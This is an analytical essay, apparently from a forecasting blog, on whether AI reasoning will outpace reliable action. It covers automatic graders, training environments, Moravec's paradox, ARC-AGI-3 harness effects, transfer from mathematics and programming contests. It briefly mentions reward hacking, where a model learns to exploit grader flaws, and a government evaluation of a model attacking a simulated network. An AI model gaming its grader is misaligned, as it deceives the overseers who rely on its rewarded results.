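Error rates like these badly weaken a training signal. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts and the checker recognises all 20. If the checker also accepts 45% of the 80 failures, it will reward 36 of them, and nearly two-thirds of the rewarded attempts will be failures.

Rosset and colleagues built a checker that accepts only 1% to 8% of failures as successes, so in this example it would reward at most six or seven. It writes its grading criteria from the task alone, then selects the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. It also grades the agent's conduct separately from the result, so an agent that did everything right but found the item sold out still gets credit for its steps. The checker agreed with human graders as often as they agreed with one another. An expert needed three weeks and 32 experiments to design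 it.

*BankerToolBench* (2026) reports a similar result for investment banking. On 13 tasks, an automatic grader agreed with the human consensus 88.2% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 84.6% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the automatic grader, because a consensus is less noisy than one person's grades. Grading finished work is also easier than grading a model in training, which can learn to exploit flaws in the grader (reward hacking).

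Agents need somewhere to practise as well. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Echoverse* that the most important applications sit behind logins and keep a lasting record of every change, so developers build imitations that an agent can break and reset. Microsoft built twelve of these, including two that each drill a single skill, such as using a date picker. Training on all twelve raised the score of a model with 9 billion parameters from 36.5% to 67.1%, within 14 points of GPT-5.4, though the model still failed about a third of the time. Epoch AI describes a growing number of start-ups that sell training environments for computer use, finance and other fields.

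Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize seven weeks after Barnett's essay came out. The company builds simulated workplaces where agents can learn to do people's jobs, so all three have a commercial interest in the idea that agents lack practice and that someone can supply it.

R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of nonstop work at five minutes each. Barnett and colleagues estimate that spending as much on reinforcement learning as leading companies spend on pre-training would require tasks that would take a person roughly 10,000 years. They propose getting many of these tasks from existing software. A model would receive a detailed specification and write a program that behaves exactly like the original, so its work could be graded objectively. But they doubt this would make models competent at management or at planning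 outside software.

Reasoning isn't always easier to check than action. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, an essay from early in the debate, distinguishes reasoning that is easy to verify from reasoning that isn't, such as deciding which research direction to pursue, and suggests that language models are worse at the second kind. Changing a flight in a simulator, meanwhile, is an action that is easy to check. Barnett's premises imply only that AI will master checkable tasks first. They put reasoning ahead of action only to the extent that actions are harder to check, and developers now have a strong incentive to make actions easier to check.

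### Moravec's paradox

A separate argument for the same order comes from evolution. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that this was because evolution had been refining sight and movement for a very long time, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

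Erdil (2024) tries to make this more precise in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. The human genome holds well under a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution must therefore have shaped the brain's structure and learning methods, with the rest coming from experience. Erdil estimates that a brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 operations by the age of 30. Leading AI models already use at least as much computation and far more data. He concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks people still do better.

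Erdil expects to find these algorithms where a skill is old and being better at it greatly improved an animal's chances of leaving descendants. Sight and movement meet both conditions, and mathematics meets neither. Basic communication is old too, but computers exchange information much faster than people do. He attributes this to communication having faced little selection until human culture took off.

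Erdil uses the spread of human ability as a rough guide to how strongly evolution selected for a skill, which nobody can measure directly. People tend to differ little in traits that have been under selection for a long time. For example, one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another, while no one's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's. The larger the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the sooner he expects AI to take over the task. He expects this to happen early for mathematical and scientific reasoning, software engineering, digital art and parts of senior management, and later for the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

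One reader objected that Olympic gymnasts are vastly better than everyone else, although movement is an ancient skill. Another replied that an ordinary person can walk a marathon in about 4.5 times the record time, whereas a beginner given 4.5 times as long to think would still lose to a chess champion. Both examples hold, so the measured gap between experts and ordinary people depends a good deal on the task and scale one picks.

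The larger problem is that Erdil's theory explains little about office work. It gives a reason to expect mathematics to come before plumbing, but no clear reason to expect it to come before running a service desk, apart from the perception needed to read a screen. Evolution has prepared people for neither calculus nor booking software. Erdil does list management, which is mostly long and loosely specified action, among the tasks that come early, although he expects a shortage of data to hold it back.

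*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applies this kind of theory to the US economy. AI models scored about 19,000 job tasks on the spread of human performance, the amount of data available, the need for unwritten know-how, and the brain's likely algorithmic advantage. Management, science and engineering scored as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as least exposed. The scores correlate at 0.72 with those of an earlier index, but that index also relied on ratings of tasks by people and GPT-4. The correlation shows that the ratings are fairly consistent, but doesn't test whether AI will take over jobs in the predicted order.

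#### The case against the paradox

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, he argues that nobody has tested it and that it reflects what AI researchers choose to study. They mostly talk about tasks on which people and machines differ. Tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, don't interest them, and tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting hit songs, attract little serious work.

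A choice like that can create the paradox even when difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are unrelated. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Knowing how hard a task is for people wouldn't help predict how hard it is for machines. But if the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both are discarded, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other.

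Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec was thinking of programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which could plan how to stack blocks. Such programs work where the rules are fixed and complete, but open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for machines. The paradox also has a poor record of prediction. People used to cite computer vision as a hard problem, until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind the breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book.

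He explains how selection could make the paradox seem true even if it isn't, but he doesn't measure the difficulty of any sample of tasks. Two recent studies have done so in a limited way. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared which puzzles people and models found harder within five families, including mazes, Minesweeper and Sudoku. The average correlation between people and a model was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude, about as high as the correlations between the models. This suggests that people and models tend to struggle with the same puzzles within a family, but it can't test Moravec's claim, which was about different kinds of task.

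*CogToM* (2026), a set of tests of how well models understand other minds, does compare different kinds of task. On most of them, the models' accuracy was roughly in line with how often two human experts agreed on the answers. On perception tasks, the experts always agreed, but the models averaged below 30%. The paper takes this as a sign of Moravec's paradox. If so, it is an exception to a broadly positive relationship. Both studies also use tasks that researchers chose because they were interesting, so Narayanan's main complaint applies to both.

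#### What remains without it

Barnett's argument loses little if Narayanan is right, because Barnett derives the order from a shortage of data and feedback and mentions Moravec only as another way to interpret the same pattern. His first three premises come from how reinforcement learning works and what mathematics is like. Narayanan suggests similar limits himself. He writes that AI can't practise legal arguments as it practises chess, because nothing can grade millions of them quickly and accurately, and that its medical reasoning can't get far beyond existing medical knowledge. He therefore doubts that AI will soon be superhuman at open-ended reasoning, but this doubt is compatible with Barnett's forecast about theorems.

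The fourth premise still holds, but in a weaker form. Much work is still hard to check or relies on know-how that nobody has written down, but Rosset and colleagues' checker and Microsoft's practice worlds suggest that developers can supply some of what is missing. The fifth premise, about skills failing to carry over, does not depend on evolution.

If Moravec's paradox doesn't hold, there is less reason to expect a long gap between superhuman reasoning and reliable action. If people act reliably because evolution gave them algorithms that nobody knows how to copy, more practice may help agents only slowly. If agents mainly lack practice and feedback, companies can buy both. Robots would probably still lag in either case, because attempts at physical tasks are slow.

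### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, gives a different reason for the delay. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), he argues that people are useful at work mainly because they improve with practice, which language models don't do. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them 5 out of 10 at these short, simple jobs. A model could pick up his preferences during a session but lost them when it ended. Detailed instructions were a poor substitute for learning through practice. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong.

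If Patel is right, the problem affects jobs much more than contest mathematics. A contest question is self-contained, so a model with no memory of earlier work is at no disadvantage. But a video editor improves by spending months learning what one channel's audience likes.

Patel also expects long computer tasks to slow training, because an agent may have to do two hours of work before anyone can see whether it succeeded. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps. If each step had included a two-hour attempt, training would have taken about 2.4 years, even with all the attempts in a step running at once. Agents can work faster than people and developers can grade partial results, so the real delay should be shorter.

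He put even odds on AI being able to do a small business's taxes by 2028, including chasing missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. For AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does, his even-odds date was 2032. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers he had interviewed, expected agents that could handle someone's taxes by the end of 2026. (Patel and Douglas are both investors in Mechanize.)

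Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that human and machine learning differ in degree. People notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning does something similar. Models need more examples and are worse at judging their own work, but they are improving on both counts. He also thought that the inability to learn on the job was seldom the main obstacle. In mid-2025, models couldn't match programmers who had only three hours for a task, and they usually failed because they got confused or were poor at acting as agents. Months of experience with one employer can't explain much of a gap that appears within three hours.

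The difference in degree may still be large. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, agreed with much of Patel's essay but gave a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028. He expects AI to speed up AI research before then, which would make the necessary inventions arrive sooner.

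Learning a task once can also be enough. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that once he has worked out how to get AI to do something, the problem is solved for good. A company has to train a replacement when an employee leaves, but it can copy a working agent as often as it likes.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel wrote that he expected gradual progress, with human-level learning perhaps another 5 to 10 years away. He also argued that training models to use browsers and spreadsheets, as companies now do, is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI isn't close.

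Agents could become reliable at particular jobs without either of those things. An airline handles the same kinds of request every day under written rules, so an agent might become reliable there by practicing beforehand. It would need an updated rulebook when the rules changed, but it wouldn't need to learn the way Patel's editors do. His argument is stronger for work like theirs, where much of the skill is knowing one employer's unwritten preferences.

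## Why expect the two to come together?

An agent can practise for an airline's service desk because a program can check the bookings database after every attempt. Many other actions also leave a result that a program can check. If enough of them do, easy checking favours much of an agent's work as well as mathematics, and the gap between superhuman reasoning and reliable action may be short. The gap may also be short because agents need to plan and recover from mistakes, and a model may learn to do both from mathematics. Finally, customers will pay more for a system that does a job than for one that only gives advice, so developers have a strong incentive to build agents.

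### Actions that a program can check

Code has tests, a computer security exercise has a target that the attacker either reaches or doesn't, and a game has a score. In all three, a model can act, get a clear result and try again as often as its developer can afford. Agents improved quickly at all three in 2026.

#### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, released a set of small computer games called ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how they work. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing changes between turns. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to learn by experiment what each control does and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the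 later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. Knowledge from the web is therefore little help. People can finish most of the games in a few minutes.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among the people who finished it. A system scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more moves than the baseline. Most people would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

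When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best AI score was about 0.5% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on September 3.

All these results come from the foundation's standard harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It is deliberately minimal and is the same for every company's models, so it is fair to compare the 0.5% score with the 62.7% reached less than six months later.

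On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness. Under the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models, one that keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and one that condenses the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at each reasoning setting.

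| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra generally needs a lot of reasoning to do well, although it oddly does worse on the "low" reasoning setting than on "none". With the memory features, it scores almost as well on "none" as on any other setting. Its main problem in the standard test was losing track of what it had already worked out.

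OpenAI's launch announcement listed Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The technology news site TNW repeated the comparison and later corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score seems to be partly due to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on the two memory features, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The low score had looked like a striking case of reasoning without the ability to act, because OpenAI credits the same model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

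*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports even larger gains from changing only the harness. Models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested the program against what had happened so far, and used it to plan. The paper reports about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize has not verified these scores, and they somewhat overstate the models' ability. The researchers reran games that went badly with a stronger model or setting and counted the better result. They also supplied the method, which players are supposed to find as part of the test. Still, the result suggests that models released by July already had most of the ability they needed to play these games.

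With the memory features and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in the number of moves even after AI could finish the games. It found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules. This is some evidence that models don't always need far more experience than people to learn something new, at least when a person can learn it in a few minutes.

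By November, the top models were at or near the maximum score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores probably come from harnesses with similar memory features, so they are comparable to Astra's 99.9% rather than its 62.7%.

Practice on similar games may explain some of the progress. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that such practice explains some of the progress on the foundation's two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of static puzzles on coloured grids. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning, possibly millions of times. The paper's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' number-to-colour code correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt gave only numbers and did not name the test. The same method would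 suit games with a score, and ARC Prize's analysis of Astra does not examine whether Astra was trained this way. If it was, the result would still show that developers can train this kind of action, but it would be weaker evidence that Astra can cope with unfamiliar situations.

#### A simulated network and a large program

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. On average, it completed 22 steps. The simulated network had no defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-protected real one.

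Three successes in ten attempts is a high rate for an attacker but a very low one for an employee. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 97% of the time, but five in a row will all succeed only about 1 time in 400. The result is therefore good evidence of peak capability on a long series of actions, but little evidence of reliability.

Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, describes a much larger project in which AI agents ported Bun's 535,496 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. That is about 49,000 lines a day, more than any programmer could write or even carefully read. His account is not independent, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025.

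A port is unusually easy to check because the old program defines what the new one should do, and Bun already had a large set of tests. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil had proposed training models on this kind of task. Bun's port suggests that agents can also do it on a real product, at a scale that would take a human team many months.

#### How much action is like this?

The main reply to these examples is that only a narrow class of actions can be checked. An agent on a service desk or in an accounts department seldom has a score that shows how well it is doing, and after a failed attempt it can't start over with the customer as if nothing had happened.

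ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a checkable task can leave out. Its designers wanted reasoning to be the hard part, so they made the games turn-based and limited the controls to a few keys and clicks. The goals never change, and the same move always has the same effect. A wasted move lowers the score but harms no one. These features make the games more like contest problems than like most jobs, so one could fairly count Astra's result as another success for reasoning. ARC Prize says that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world and that it does not claim Astra is AGI.

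The checks in the other two cases also cover only part of the job. Tests can show that the new version of Bun behaves like the old one, but not whether its programmers will find the new code easy to change. The network exercise had no penalty for setting off alarms. Whether work is acceptable to an employer can depend on things a test leaves out.

Ethan Mollick's experience with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 illustrates how some of a model's work takes much longer to check than the rest. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing), he describes asking the model to turn a tiny USB keyboard, with a few lights and a knob, into a games console. On the first try, it worked out how to control the device from the code of two existing apps and wrote six games. He also asked it to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It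 screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter-like service for equipment sales representatives, and read public agendas from 201 local governments for the first issue. Mollick could see at once whether the games worked, but he will need a year to find out whether the business does, and a model can't practise on millions of businesses.

Developers can add checks to some work that lacks them, as the earlier examples of automatic graders and imitation websites show, but someone has to build each grader or website. *ARC-AGI-3* sets nearly the same two conditions as Barnett for automating a field with reasoning models, background knowledge and exact feedback. It predicts that companies will pay for data and verifiers first where they can make the money back. On this view, the ability to act reliably will arrive field by field, not all at once with reasoning or after it. Programming comes early because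 it is valuable and already has tests, and other work follows as someone decides it is worth the expense.

### Does practice at mathematics make a better agent?

Developers would not need a verifier for every job if the skills a model learned from mathematics carried over to other work. Barnett's case for a long gap assumes they mostly don't, but there is some reason to hope they do. R1-Zero learned to go back over its work without being shown how, and an agent that lands on the wrong web page needs to do much the same.

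#### Training on mathematics alone

The direct way to find out whether learning mathematics improves a model's other abilities is to train it only on mathematics, then test it on other things. Huan, Li and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models with their base models on mathematics, science questions, planning, programming and following instructions. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere.

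Those models came from different developers, who had used different data and methods, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment on the open model Qwen3-14B. They trained two copies only on mathematics, one by imitating worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while imitation tended to damage the model's general abilities.

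This counts against Barnett's assumption, since reinforcement learning is the method he expects to produce superhuman mathematicians. But it may be weaker evidence of transfer than it first appears. Huan and colleagues also found that imitation had changed the models' internal activity and choice of words far more than reinforcement learning had. Part of the advantage of reinforcement learning is therefore that it does less harm to a model's existing abilities, and a model that keeps its old abilities hasn't necessarily gained new ones. The tests also consisted largely of questions answered in a single reply. Answering a question about a plan is much easier than carrying one out over several hundred steps, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

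#### Similar scores, different skills

Another approach is to look for an agent's skills within mathematics. *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits problem solving into planning, carrying out single steps, and feedback. The planning tasks include choosing the next step in a half-finished solution. In the feedback tasks, a model judges whether a solution is correct, finds the first mistake and suggests a repair. Some of the results follow, in percent.

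| Model | AIME 2025 | Planning | Feedback | Single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0 | 33.5 | 46.7 | 53.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.7 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 64.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.7 | 34.2 | 48.3 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 89.3 |

GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro have the same AIME score, but Gemini is much better at feedback. Llama 4 Scout can hardly do the contest, yet it beats GLM-4.7 at planning and feedback. Across the seven models compared, AIME scores correlate at about 0.7 with scores for single steps, but at −0.2 with planning and 0.1 with feedback.

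Kuang and colleagues describe a failure that would be familiar to anyone who has watched an agent go wrong. A model receives a partial solution that has already factored an equation in whole numbers into two expressions whose product is zero, so the next step is to examine each factor separately. Several models knew the mathematics but did not continue from the partial solution. They multiplied the factors out again or skipped straight to an answer.

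The scores need some caution. GLM-4.7 got only 43.5% on isolated calculations, and a model that can solve nearly every AIME problem can surely calculate better than that. It seems more likely that it often failed to give its answers in the required form. That would be a weakness in an agent, which must send commands in exactly the right format, but it isn't a weakness in planning. The planning tasks also compare a model's next step with a single reference solution, so a different but sensible step can lose marks. The labels for the mistake-finding task came from GPT-4o, a much older and weaker model than the ones being tested.

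Kuang and colleagues suggest that specialised training in mathematics may somewhat weaken a model's skills as an agent. Their data can't establish this, because the models differ in size, developer and every stage of training. Still, the results make it unsafe to infer from a high contest score that a model will plan well or notice its own mistakes.

#### Comparing whole fields

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in September 2026, at 166, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. Astra scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167 in that field but 164 overall. Astra's scores in the two fields differ by six points, which is more than its four-point overall lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

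Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains that the method behind these scores compares models with one another. A task counts as hard if other models tend to fail it, even if most people would find it easy. Astra's scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering therefore mean that it is further ahead of other models in mathematics, not that it is better at mathematics than at programming by human standards. It could be superhuman in both fields, or in neither, and have the same two scores.

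The indices are also limited evidence of transfer. Companies train the same models on both subjects, so the two scores can rise together without one skill helping the other. Telling the difference requires an experiment like Huan and colleagues', with training on mathematics alone.

Skill seems to transfer only partly between mathematics and software engineering. If it transferred freely, the leader in mathematics would normally lead in software engineering too. But in most generations, Anthropic's models have been stronger in software than in mathematics, relative to their overall level. The gap may be closing, since Epoch AI found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had mathematics scores within a point of their overall scores. The difference between the fields suggests that what a company chooses to train for still matters a good deal. Software engineering benchmarks usually have tests, however,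 so comparing the two fields gives no direct evidence about work without tests.

The ARC results show a sharper contrast between two kinds of task that look alike. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use the same kind of coloured grid as the games, but the puzzles are static and come with worked examples. On ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% and 81.7% on the two puzzle tests and 2.55% on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81%. These two models may have been trained on puzzles like these, and better memory might raise their game scores a lot, as it did for OpenAI's models. Even so, skill at the puzzles has clearly not been enough to do well at the games.

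Astra improved unevenly over its predecessor. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rise from 83.0% to 97.6%. Tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, summarised by TNW, found that Astra was better at long pieces of office work but worse at another set of economically valuable tasks and at banking support, which is the closest of the three to an airline's service desk. One pair of models can't show that gains in mathematics never help with such work, but here a large gain in mathematics came with a decline in banking support.

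Overall, the evidence suggests some transfer, mostly between similar tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can improve a model's answers in other subjects, but none of this evidence shows that it makes an agent reliable at a job it hasn't practised.

### The incentive to build agents

Even without transfer, developers could close the gap by working on agents directly, and they have good reasons to do so. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, set these out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), years before chatbots were capable enough to be turned into useful agents. By a "tool AI" he meant one that only produces information, as a route planner does, and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. Some people had hoped that developers would stop at tools for safety, because a tool can't act by itself. Gwern thought this unlikely for two reasons.

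The first reason is economic. Having a person read and approve every recommendation is slow and expensive, so a company that lets its system act will tend to beat a competitor that doesn't, most obviously where speed matters, as in financial trading.

Gwern's other reason is that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. Thinking involves many choices, such as which calculation to do next, which data to collect, which experiment to run and when to stop. A system that learns to make these choices well will get more from the same computation than one that just processes whatever it receives. For instance, a program that can choose its own training examples often needs fewer of them.

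Reasoning models fit this second argument well. Within a single answer, they already choose whether to check a step, abandon an approach or carry on. With tools, they can do more. In a separate test on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox where it could run its own code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, the model first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then wrote one for the combat rules, another for the patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

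The economic argument has also held up so far. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", and advertises Astra's ability to fill in forms, update customer records and organise calendars. According to TNW, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sell harnesses as products. The AI newsletter Latent Space describes using Astra to manage 20 to 50 other agents at a time. It puts the cost at about $100 for two days of work that a junior engineer would do for $200 to $1,000 a day. The newsletter had early access from OpenAI and doesn't say how often the agents failed. One reader sensibly commented that the comparison should use the cost of each piece of reliable, finished work, including human review.

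An incentive to build reliable agents doesn't provide the means to build them. Companies, for example, have long wanted a dependable automatic customer-service agent. But money can buy practice environments and graders, so the incentive widens the range of actions that can be checked. How quickly that range grows depends on how much each extension costs.

Gwern's argument about intelligence also applies to both reasoning and acting in the world. A model that can run code, search the literature and choose its own experiments should be better both at mathematics and as an assistant. If tools and agency improve both abilities, they don't obviously narrow the gap between the two.

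Another weakness of the economic argument is that it depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose a mistake costs an airline $200 on average, and a person can check a transaction for $3 and will catch every mistake. If the agent gets 2% of transactions wrong, mistakes cost an average of $4 per unchecked transaction, so the airline should keep the person. If the agent gets only 1% wrong, that average falls to $2, and the airline saves money by letting it act alone. Checking saves money when the failure rate is higher than the cost of a check divided by the cost of a mistake, which here is 1.5%.

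Until an agent gets below that rate, competition favours companies that use it under supervision, because the agent still does most of the work. Developers can earn more by lowering the failure rate, but how low it must be before supervision is no longer worth its cost varies widely from task to task. An airline might stop checking seat changes, where a mistake costs a few dollars, years before it stops checking large refunds.

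## How strong are reasoning models in contests and on problems with known answers?

Contests give the most direct comparison between reasoning models and people. Both attempt the same new problems under a time limit, and judges mark their work using answers or tests. If easy checking lets AI pull ahead, as Barnett argues, AI should overtake the best humans in contests first. It did so in programming in the summer of 2026. In mathematics it matched the best students, but the main contest can't show whether it is better than them because a few students get full marks.

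### Programming

Entrants in a programming contest write programs that must produce the right output for hidden test cases within strict limits on running time and memory. The obvious method is usually far too slow, and the hard part is finding a faster one.

OpenAI's first strong results came from Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates entrants much as chess federations rate players. In simulated contests, o1 reached about the 89th percentile, and its successor, o3, reached a rating of about 2,700, in the top 0.2%. El-Kishky, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, credited the gains to more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and judged that the models nearly matched the best humans.

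AI systems took longer to do well at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Contestants get three problems in each of two five-hour sessions. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, with part marks for programs that handle only the easier cases, and contestants can submit 50 programs per problem. In 2024 OpenAI's entry just missed a bronze medal. A year later an OpenAI system ranked sixth against 330 contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

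At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), each team of three university students shared one computer and had five hours to solve 12 problems. A program earned credit only if it passed every test. OpenAI's entry, a group of general reasoning models, solved all 12, one more than the best human team. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. A wrong submission adds 20 minutes to a team's total time, but that total only breaks ties, so the failed submissions didn't affect the result.

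#### AtCoder

The AtCoder World Tour Finals are not restricted to students, and the dozen or so finalists are among the best contest programmers in the world. One division sets optimisation problems like those in *ALE-Bench*, and the other sets problems with exact solutions. In 2025 OpenAI's model led the optimisation contest for most of its ten hours, then lost to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho. The model wasn't good enough to enter the exact-solution division.

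In 2026 OpenAI won both. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had picked an optimisation problem meant to favour people. Dębiak roughly guessed that people would have needed several more days to reach the same score.

The exact division lasted seven hours and had five problems, two of them unusually hard even for AtCoder. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points. The runner-up scored 4,300, and there were two problems that no human finalist solved. After two hours the system had failed several times on the two hardest problems, and it needed about three hours to solve the first of them. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, said that the system had no internet access and consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small harness for using more computation.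 He also said that six months earlier OpenAI couldn't have solved most of these problems. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the problems were new and the human finalists competed in person.

#### A thousand programs for one problem

A few weeks later an Nvidia system beat the top contestant at the IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system ran during the contest, before the problems became public, and scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold threshold was 361.12. The best of the nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 (also reported in Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026). The system had the same time limit and 50 submissions per problem as the students, and no internet access. Nobody from the IOI supervised the run,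 so the result is unofficial.

The method is a large search guided by the judge's feedback:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem.
2. Software sorts the programs into ten groups by similarity and submits one from each group.
3. The judge returns the score for each part of the problem, and the model writes another 200 programs with those scores and three of the earlier attempts in front of it.
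4. After four such rounds, the model writes 1,000 programs and a set of tests. The software runs every program on the tests and submits the ten that do best.

The system could write up to 1,800 programs for each problem, and it used as many as 760 Nvidia GB300 chips. The same model is much weaker with one attempt per problem, averaging about 317 points on the 2025 problems, when gold required 438.3.

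Ficek and colleagues also tested a smaller model on the 2025 problems after each stage of its development. It scored 130 points at first. Training it to imitate a stronger model's solutions raised the score to 280, and reinforcement learning added only another 11 points. Five rounds of search and feedback then raised it to 468, enough for gold. The small gain from reinforcement learning is a little surprising, because the method is supposed to be the main way to reach superhuman reasoning. But the run was short and used about 2,800 problems, and the stronger model had presumably had plenty of reinforcement learning itself.

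IOI scoring suits this kind of search because it keeps the best result on each part of a problem and doesn't penalize failures, so it measures something close to pass@k. The results still varied between runs. A simpler version of the system, which Nvidia ran five times after the contest, averaged 521.7 points, but its lowest score was 495.0, slightly below Xu's.

### The mathematical olympiad

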